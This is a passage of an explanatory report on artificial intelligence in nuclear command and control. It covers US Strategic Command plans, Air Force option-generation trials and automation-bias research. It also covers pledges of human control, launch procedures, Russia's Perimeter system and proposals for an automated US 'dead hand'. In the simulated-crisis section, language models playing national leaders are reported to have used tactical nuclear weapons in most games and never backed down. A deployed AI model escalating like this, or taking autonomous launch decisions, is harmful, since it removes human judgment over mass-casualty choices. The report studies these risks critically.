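Cotton set out his plans in written testimony to the Senate in March 2025. According to Saltini and colleagues, it was the command's first annual statement to include a section on AI in NC3. He called AI "central" to modernising the system and listed its uses as data processing, faster sharing with allies and better decision support. Under his plans, people would keep the final say over nuclear use.

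His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further in March 2026, writing that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, quotes him in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In August 2026 Correll told reporters that the Pentagon was looking at ways of "expanding options" for the president, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He did not link this to AI, but more options would mean more work for planners and their software.

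It is harder to tell how far any of this has reached the nuclear system itself. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. His view carries weight because he is a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, but it is in some tension with Cotton's testimony, which he quotes in the same article. Saltini and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that the integration of cutting-edge AI was "highly likely" to be underway. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those projects concern research and the testing of models for nuclear risks, so they are weak evidence about command systems.

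The most recent outside judgement is closer to Shanahan's. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited an article they had written two years earlier and found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They knew of some progress, for example in NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Correll's statement is compatible with this, since a headquarters can use AI heavily to analyse data without installing it in the equipment that warns of attacks or carries orders.

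Shanahan's main worry is that AI in systems adjacent to nuclear command and control will influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. For example, an intelligence summary that a language model drafted for a conventional campaign may end up in the assessment of whether an enemy is preparing its nuclear forces. He proposes that leaders require disclosure whenever anyone has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. The rule would be easy to introduce, but it would work only if each office kept track of where its information came from.

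### How good are machine-made options?

The best published figures on machine-generated military options come from conventional air warfare. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies worked alongside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and wrote programs to help them decide, for example, which aircraft should attack a newly found target.

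After the second round, the Air Force reported that the programs made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. In a later round, 97 per cent of the best program's options were workable, compared with 48 per cent of those from human teams, which took about 19 minutes.

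The later comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best of several programs against human teams in general. Software did less well in another test, which Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described in September 2025. It produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of its plans would have worked. The faults could be subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

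The speed is real, then, but it moves the work from writing options to checking them. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is some 300 for each. No commander can read 300 plans in a crisis, so the program's ranking determines which ones anybody looks at. Even a short list needs care. If each option has a 97 per cent chance of being workable, independently of the others, the chance that a list of ten contains at least one dud is

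1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. A president with ten minutes could spend one minute on each option, and the dud would not necessarily stand out.

DASH is probably informative about the practical side of nuclear planning, such as whether a bomber can reach a target in time. It can't show whether a machine would choose wisely among nuclear options. Experienced battle managers could grade the DASH plans because they know what works in the air, but nobody has comparable experience of fighting a nuclear war.

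### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A program that forecasts an enemy's reaction needs some model of how leaders behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how language models behave as leaders in a fictional confrontation between two nuclear powers. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

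On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a simulated accident made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave way or withdrew, even when losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply.

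A deadline also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit and lost them all, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. This finding is probably the most relevant to NC3, because a missile in flight imposes a deadline. A model that seemed cautious in tests without time pressure might give different advice if the prompt included the fact that impact was twelve minutes away.

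People have cited the 95 per cent figure for broader claims than the study supports. It comes from 20 of 21 games, all played under one set of rules that offered nuclear use as a series of steps and rewarded winning. No real lives were at stake, the models had no human advisers, and newer models may behave differently. The study is good evidence that these three models would not reliably refuse to use nuclear weapons in a game, but it doesn't establish the probability of any outcome in a real crisis.

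*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same teams. The two groups agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to decisions about arms control and acquiring nuclear weapons.

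In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, accepts that no computer should decide on nuclear use, and cites Payne's result. He nevertheless wants the Pentagon to use language models to forecast how an enemy would react. In his invented example, American conventional weapons destroy a Chinese naval base on Hainan. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several.

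He argues that if models predict enemy behaviour better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That condition is hard to test. If a model put the chance of a nuclear strike on Guam at 10 per cent when the true chance was 5, a standard statistical calculation shows that a tester would need the outcomes of more than 200 comparable crises to have a good chance of detecting the error. Almost no such crises have occurred. Payne's results raise a more specific concern, because a model that escalates when it plays a leader may also predict too much escalation by enemy leaders. If it exaggerated the chance of an enemy nuclear strike, its forecast would strengthen the case for striking first.

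However, human forecasts of such events are just as untested, and officers don't always write down their assumptions. A program that listed reactions planners had overlooked would be useful even if its percentages meant nothing, though it would be safer to leave the percentages out.

### How people use a machine's advice

Promises to leave the decision to humans depend on people being willing to reject bad advice. Experiments on automation bias suggest that they often aren't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft. Some had a program that announced events and recommended actions, and all had gauges they had been told were completely reliable. When the program failed to announce an event, the students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it facing the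 same events. When the program recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a related simulator study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who dealt with the warning shut down the engine. Many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

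Experience with AI may help people judge how far to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If this carries over to governments, a president who had seen two or three impressive demonstrations might be a riskier user than one who had seen none.

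None of these studies put anyone in charge of nuclear weapons. Warning officers handle ambiguous signals every day, which may make them more sceptical than a student or a pilot. In June 1980 the officers suspected an error but still let the alert continue. The president and a few advisers, who would choose an option, get much less practice.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar. It can fire automatically or with a person's approval. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery fired with a person's approval and shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the equipment the Tornado used to identify itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was also cut off from the wider network that might have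 corrected the mistake, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

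The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted how few enemy missiles there were. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile reports alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. In nuclear warning, every large attack that a system has ever reported has been false.

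The Patriot cases involved professional crews in combat, which makes them stronger evidence than any laboratory study. But those crews had one screen and one minute to decide, while a president would be on a conference call with several command posts, and nuclear procedures deliberately include more checks. The comparison is closest when all those posts see the output of the same software, because in the Tornado case the lack of a second source of information did more harm than the lack of a human.

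At a 2025 conference that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that a human must be in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to know whether an AI system's output was right. That is a good reason for caution, but a person who sees only the corrupted data can't know either.

### What the promises of human control cover

Official promises have mostly addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording for seven nuclear-armed states. Their promises differ widely in scope.

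| Promise | What it places under human control | Does it reach warnings and options? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if they count as critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
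| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
| Pentagon official, February 2026 | Decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | People play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons | Unclear |

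The Pentagon restated its policy in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its model Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior defence official as saying that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that the department was not considering any policy that would give the decision to AI. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, replied in the same article that the question was how far AI would affect the human's decision.

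Three months later, the administration's treaty report used broader language, which covered informing the president's decision "in all cases". This can't mean that a person approves each step, because warning software already raises alerts without anyone approving them. It probably means that a person reviews the information at some point, but the report doesn't specify where. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't clarify this, because it concerns weapons that need a person to select and authorise their targets, not a program that ranks five options.

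The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* summarises section 1638, in which Congress said that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards. The section covers the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. It therefore applies to the software that checks an emergency action message, but the Biden-Xi statement does not. An AI model that gave the president a misleading forecast would violate neither the section nor the statement.

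President Biden and President Xi Jinping made their statement on 16 November 2024. It matters mainly because China had not joined the earlier Western promises, and Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step". Two years later, it is unclear whether either country has done anything to implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which could cover this issue.

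Britain's AI strategy of June 2022 went beyond the joint paper, promising to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. This openly allows AI in those systems. France relies on the joint paper and cited it again in 2026. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that the US State Department's draft declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

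Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for people is the hardest to interpret because it leaves room for machines in other roles, including the semi-automatic retaliation system Perimeter. In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia accepted human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint, but it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. The objection has some merit, since the Western phrases are no better defined than "decisive role", but Russia hasn't offered a definition that others could check either.

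The broadest promise has the least support from the states it concerns. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. In the preamble, it expressed concern about distorted information, shorter response times, automation bias and the false statements that language models sometimes generate, so its concerns plainly went beyond the launch decision.

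In committee on 6 November 2025, 115 states voted for the draft resolution, 8 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Since most of them had already promised human control in some form, they probably objected to accepting outside rules for their command systems, even though the resolution does not bind them.

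No nuclear-armed states are negotiating how to define or enforce any of these promises, according to the Arms Control Association. Even with a definition, compliance would be difficult to verify. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a launch needs two people to turn keys, but not that those people had properly questioned a ranked list.

### Would faster software give leaders more time?

American commanders expect better data and faster, automated planning to leave the president more of the available time to think, and to provide choices that planners did not foresee. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, imagined a president asking for something outside the existing plans. He said he would rather answer that he needed a couple of minutes to prepare options than a couple of hours.

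The example is persuasive, but it applies best to a slow crisis. A president who learns that missiles will land in 20 minutes would choose from options prepared long before, so faster planning would save little time. New options take hours to build, but leaders are more likely to need them in a conflict that unfolds over days, when a two-hour delay is less dangerous. Faster readiness reports and better warning could help in both situations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that warning and decision support will be among the first uses of AI.

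Critics doubt that leaders would use the saved minutes to think. Kimball argues that speed may weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions based on them. In peacetime, lawyers, intelligence analysts and senior officers can take weeks to examine a target. If software changed the target list several times a day, an officer would have to approve each change with far less scrutiny, but a president who later chose the option would still assume that somebody had examined it.

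Shanahan fears false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Saltini, later the primer's lead author, made a similar case in a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. She warned that the newest models could present false information as fact, that nobody could fully trace their reasoning, and that attackers might manipulate them.

The two sides disagree more about institutions than about the technology. Cotton and Correll don't want a machine to decide, and Shanahan sees clear value in AI for tasks such as weapon safety. Whether preparing options faster helps depends largely on who controls the time saved. Requiring a new option to wait for a second team, working from separate data, would give up some of the speed and keep much of the benefit, but neither commander has publicly proposed such a rule.

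## Sending and carrying out launch orders, including after leaders are killed

Once a US president has chosen an option, people release the order, machines transmit it, and people check it and turn the keys. This works only if somebody is alive to give the order. The United States and the Soviet Union both spent decades working out what should happen if everyone who could give it was dead, and they reached different answers.

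### From the president to the launch keys

The US president does not need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear strike. Senior officers may advise, but must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps, using open documents and interviews with former officials. Some of its timings are approximate because they come from press reports and a former launch officer.

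The president first proves his identity with a code on a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". This code can't unlock or launch anything, although journalists often call it "the nuclear codes". The command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, then turns the order into an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take as little as a minute.

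Public descriptions of the software that sends emergency messages are about 25 years old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Improved Emergency Message Automated Transmission System (IEMATS)* describes a terminal called DIRECT, which General Dynamics had installed in seven command centres. It could automatically prepare, send, acknowledge and relay messages on every available channel, but it released no message until two people had approved it. Nextgov's *System speeds nuclear messages* (2001) put the cost at about $60 million and reported that the Air Force would at first use DIRECT probably only five days a week, while it phased out the older system. A data sheet on that older system, *Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS)*, lists one main data network and several alternatives, including satellite, low-frequency and high-frequency radio, though crews need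 only one good copy of a message.

Each launch crew at a missile base has two officers. They take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the launch order. If the codes match, they enter the plan number and the unlock codes, then turn their keys together at the set time. This two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a critical step alone. On a submarine, the captain and his deputy take a firing key from a safe, and a launch reportedly needs four people.

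| Step | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the order | The president orders; an officer checks his identity | Carry the call |
| Composing the message | Two people approve its release | Format and encrypt it |
| Relaying | Operators can correct and resend it | Send it over several networks |
| Authenticating | Both officers compare the codes | Receive and display the message |
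| Preparing the missiles | Crews enter the plan number and unlock codes | Load the targets |
| Launching | Crews turn their keys | Count the crews' votes and ignite the engines |
| Flight | Nothing | Steer to the target |

Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarines need about 15.

### Why two crews out of five are enough

Five two-officer crews watch over each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch.

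The number of votes is a compromise between "always" launching when ordered and "never" launching otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each crew has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out a genuine order and a one in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without one, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of an unauthorised launch |
|---|---|---|
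| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | 41 in 100 | Practically zero |

Requiring a second crew's vote protects against a rogue crew. It makes an unauthorised launch 5,000 times less likely, and a genuine order is still almost certain to succeed. But the crews are independent only in how they respond to a message, so if a false order with valid codes reached all five, they would all have the same reason to believe it. Protection against a false order therefore depends on the codes and on the people who release the message.

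### Code locks

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Several wrong attempts can disable the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops worked close to them. Land-based missiles have a comparable lock in their launch system. Because the code arrives with the order, officers who have the keys can't launch on their own.

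How well a code lock protects a missile depends on how the code is handled. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock code set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile.

Code locks can also stop forces from launching when they are supposed to, because a destroyed headquarters can't send a code. Submarines were the last to get the locks. According to Knight-Boyle, until 1997 a US submarine crew that had lost contact could technically launch without a code from outside.

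### Why nobody controls the missile in flight

Before launch, the crew's computer loads the target into the missile. During the first few minutes of flight, sensors on board measure the missile's acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these readings to steer the engines. The missile needs no signal from the ground, so there is none for an enemy to jam. After the engines stop, it follows a path shaped almost entirely by gravity.

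Missiles on test flights carry a receiver for a self-destruct command, and engineers could add one to operational missiles. But an enemy who learned the code could then destroy a whole strike in flight. The designers chose reliability over the chance to correct a mistake after launch, so every human check has to come before ignition.

### Command posts in the air

An aircraft in flight is hard to target, which makes it a good backup for command posts on the ground. Strategic Air Command began flying an airborne command post, called Looking Glass, on 3 February 1961. According to Boensch's *The Airborne Command Post System* (2024), at least one such aircraft was always in the air with a general on board until 24 July 1990. Other aircraft formed a radio chain from Washington to the missile fields.

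From 1967, crews on some of these aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. In peacetime they had no access to armed missiles except for tests. Otherwise, they could gain access only if the ground crews granted it or were dead. If the ground crews were dead, their silence presumably triggered the switch, which makes this a mild form of fail-deadly design. A fault can also cause silence, as in 2010, when one cut contact with 50 US missiles. But here silence only passed control to another human crew, who still needed a valid order.

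The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *E-4B*, current as of June 2024, also contradicts the claim in Cortino and Murphy's primer that one of the four E-4Bs is always flying. According to the fact sheet, at least one is on alert around the clock "at one of many bases". Keeping one in the air permanently would require each of the four to fly almost 2,200 hours a year. Cortino and Murphy may have confused the E-4B with Looking Glass.

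Since 1998 the Navy's E-6B has flown the Looking Glass mission as well as relaying orders to submarines. The Air Force now wants Looking Glass back. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy's 'Looking Glass' Mission*, reports that the Air Force invited companies to discuss a new aircraft in December 2025, and quotes an analyst who thinks the mission may go to the E-4C, the E-4B's successor. Cortino and Murphy expect the E-6B's replacement in the late 2020s and the E-4C only in the mid to late 2030s. If both dates hold, the Air Force will need another way to carry out the mission for several years.

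### Orders given in advance

A president can also decide beforehand what officers should do if he dies. In the 1950s the United States had poor communications and almost no missile warning, so President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

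Knight-Boyle describes standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, that were in force from 1957 to 1968. They provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had done nothing. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did.

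Under Furtherance, "automatic" meant that officers would carry out a decision already made, not that a computer would launch weapons. Other governments may use the word in the same way.

### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that American missiles in West Germany could destroy Moscow within minutes. The Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if they did. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1984 and put it on duty in 1985.

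Most detailed accounts of the Soviet Dead Hand system trace back to Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped build it. Two of these accounts agree on the main sequence of steps: ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) and Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

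1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation, tremors and pressure waves.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the political and military leaders.
4. If it has detected explosions and can't reach the leaders, the decision passes to three duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker.
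5. If they decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.
6. The rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders directly to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Perimeter requires a command, sensor readings and the absence of a signal before people can fire. The leaders can presumably switch it off again while they are alive. Nobody can reverse anything after step 5.

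Steps 2 and 3 are not fully independent, because a nuclear explosion can also destroy communications. One bomb in the wrong place might meet both conditions, even if it went off by accident or in a terrorist attack. Leaders would still have had to switch the system on first.

The last step removes a safeguard against false orders that exists in normal operations, because Perimeter replaced thousands of officers with three. Almost 6,000 officers are on duty at the rocket forces' combat posts, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Beudot reports that in Soviet exercises, many officers who received a launch order tried to telephone headquarters to confirm it. After a real attack there might have been nobody to answer, and the designers regarded the officers' hesitation as a weakness, but it also protects against false orders.

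### Is it fully automatic?

News reports often leave out the duty officers. The Moscow Times (2020) mentions reports of a system that "would automatically trigger ICBM launches". Yarynich denied that launches would be automatic, and ABC News, citing Nicholas Thompson's interviews with him, reported that the system wasn't totally automatic. Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered a version without people but decided against it. Pavel Podvig has also said that Perimeter needs people to launch.

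These accounts agree partly because Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich, and other writers rely on their work. If he was wrong, or if engineers changed the system after he left, the later accounts would repeat the error. Still, he had worked on the system and had little to gain from talking. Reports of a fully automatic mode usually lack a comparable witness, so the semi-automatic version is much more likely to be right for the 1980s.

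Yarynich and Hoffman differed on how much the officers would have decided for themselves. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to launch, since killing more people would serve no purpose. Hoffman suspected that well-drilled officers would press the button once they had completed their short checklist. Hoffman's view fits the experiments on automation bias better, though none has tested people who believe their country has just been destroyed.

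Perimeter probably still exists. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who was the rocket forces' chief of staff from 1994 to 1996, said in November 2018 that it was functioning and had been improved, in an interview that Interfax reported and Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* notes that it is unclear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved". President Putin told officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, but none of the three men has publicly said whether the duty officers are still part of Perimeter. There is no good public evidence that it uses machine learning.

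### The American command rocket

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Cortino and Murphy date the development of the Emergency Rocket Communications System to 1961. Later versions used Minuteman missiles in Missouri, which carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. Officers would record an emergency action message on the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast it for up to half an hour. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

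The hardware resembled Perimeter's, but the American rocket sent its message to crews, who still had to authenticate it, unlock their weapons and turn their keys. It also had no sensors to detect explosions and no test for lost contact, so it needed a surviving commander to give the order. It was therefore less useful than Perimeter if an attack killed everyone with authority to order a launch, but much safer if someone launched the rocket by mistake.

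### Did Perimeter make an early launch less likely?

According to *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion piece in The Citizen, Yarynich argued that Perimeter restrained the Soviet leadership. He reasoned that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which another source, Zheleznyakov, said that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

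The argument can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the warning is real, and *s* the share of the retaliation that would still happen if he waited. Suppose he considers launching on a false alarm exactly as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. He will then launch early only if

p × (1 − s) > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1 / (2 − s)

The share *s* depends on the chance that an order gets through after the leadership has died and on the proportion of missiles that survive. We assume that Perimeter raises the chance of the order getting through from 20 to 90 per cent.

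| Missiles that survive | Certainty needed to launch early, without Perimeter | With Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 84% |
| 20% | 51% | 55% |

If most missiles survive, Yarynich is right that a leader can wait for much better evidence. But Perimeter hardly helps if few survive, because there is little left to launch. Yesin made the same point in 2018 when he said that "we will have little left" by the time the system works. Much of the benefit that Yarynich credited to Perimeter therefore comes from mobile missiles and submarines. The calculation also leaves out the new risk that an activated Perimeter retaliates by mistake.

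The secrecy around Perimeter offers some support for his view. A system can frighten an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, yet when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about Perimeter, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets "were more sensible than that". But the Soviet government kept many things secret, including some that would have been more effective if disclosed.

No historical case is a good test of whether Perimeter makes leaders more willing to wait when they receive a warning. Petrov's false alarm came before Perimeter was in service. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin waited, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether Perimeter was switched on or influenced him. Russia has also kept its ability to launch on warning, so its leaders evidently don't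 regard Perimeter as a replacement for it, and at most Perimeter gave them a reason to wait.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance.

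These words could describe either a computer that launches missiles or sealed orders given to a few trusted officers, as under Furtherance. The second reading is more plausible because North Korea has no known sensor network like Perimeter's, and officers with written orders are cheaper and harder to hack. In 2023 state media reported a test of a nuclear management system called "nuclear trigger" but didn't explain how much of it was automatic.

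The condition in the law is worrying under either reading. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and lost contact, while the law requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. A conventional strike on a headquarters might be enough, or perhaps a cyber attack. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons, and the law is probably meant to deter that. A vague threat may deter as well as a real machine. But officers who had such orders and lost contact with Pyongyang during a conventional war would have to decide what "in danger" meant, perhaps within minutes.

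### Should the United States build a dead hand?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons leave a president too little time. They quoted a RAND Corporation engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning and destroy the command system first.

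They considered three responses to shrinking decision time. The country could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to, or place missiles close to the enemy's borders to put it under equal time pressure. They also proposed a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for each kind of attack, and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised this as giving AI control over the launch button. That is accurate for the fourth option, but they concluded that their main concern was shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose.

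The proposed system would be more dangerous than Perimeter because it would automate launch on warning. It would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles, while Perimeter reacts to nuclear explosions, after a real attack has begun. In the earlier example with invented numbers, sensors and shared faults produced a false confirmation of an attack about once in 35 years. Officers can still reject a false confirmation, but an automatic system could launch in response to each one.

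O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that most of the threat was not new. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle takes longer than an ordinary missile to travel a long distance, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so no surprise attack can prevent retaliation.

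O'Brien also doubted that a machine could understand such an attack. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, but conceded that nuclear war allows no learning by repetition. O'Brien added that a Go program always has accurate information about where the pieces are. In a war, an enemy would feed the sensors false data and destroy some of them, so the machine might have to decide with damaged and misleading information. He wanted AI to help analysts instead. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

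In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) saw benefits in AI for communications and decision support but judged automated retaliation "highly risky" and recommended avoiding it.

Lowther and McGiffin are right that an attack could kill the president and his successors before anyone gives an order. But speed is a poor remedy, because any surviving submarines could retaliate hours later. The country would instead need someone with the authority to decide. O'Brien suggested more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft and a version of Britain's letters of last resort. Every new British prime minister writes these by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if the government has been destroyed.

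Britain's letters of last resort keep the decision with people and need no sensors. They also require a crew that can launch without a code from outside, so British submarines have no lock that needs one. American submarines have had such a lock since 1997. To adopt similar letters, the US Navy would have to keep the code on board or remove the lock.

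## Drones that carry nuclear weapons or threaten nuclear forces

A drone is any vehicle without a crew, whether it flies, drives or travels under water. Russia is developing drones that carry nuclear warheads, and Ukrainian drones with ordinary explosives have already hit Russian nuclear bombers and warning radars. Both kinds of drone operate close to nuclear weapons and have less human contact than a bomber crew or a launch officer does.

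### What a drone can do alone

A drone can perform some functions by itself while a person keeps the others.

| Function | What the machine does | Typical result of an error |
|---|---|---|
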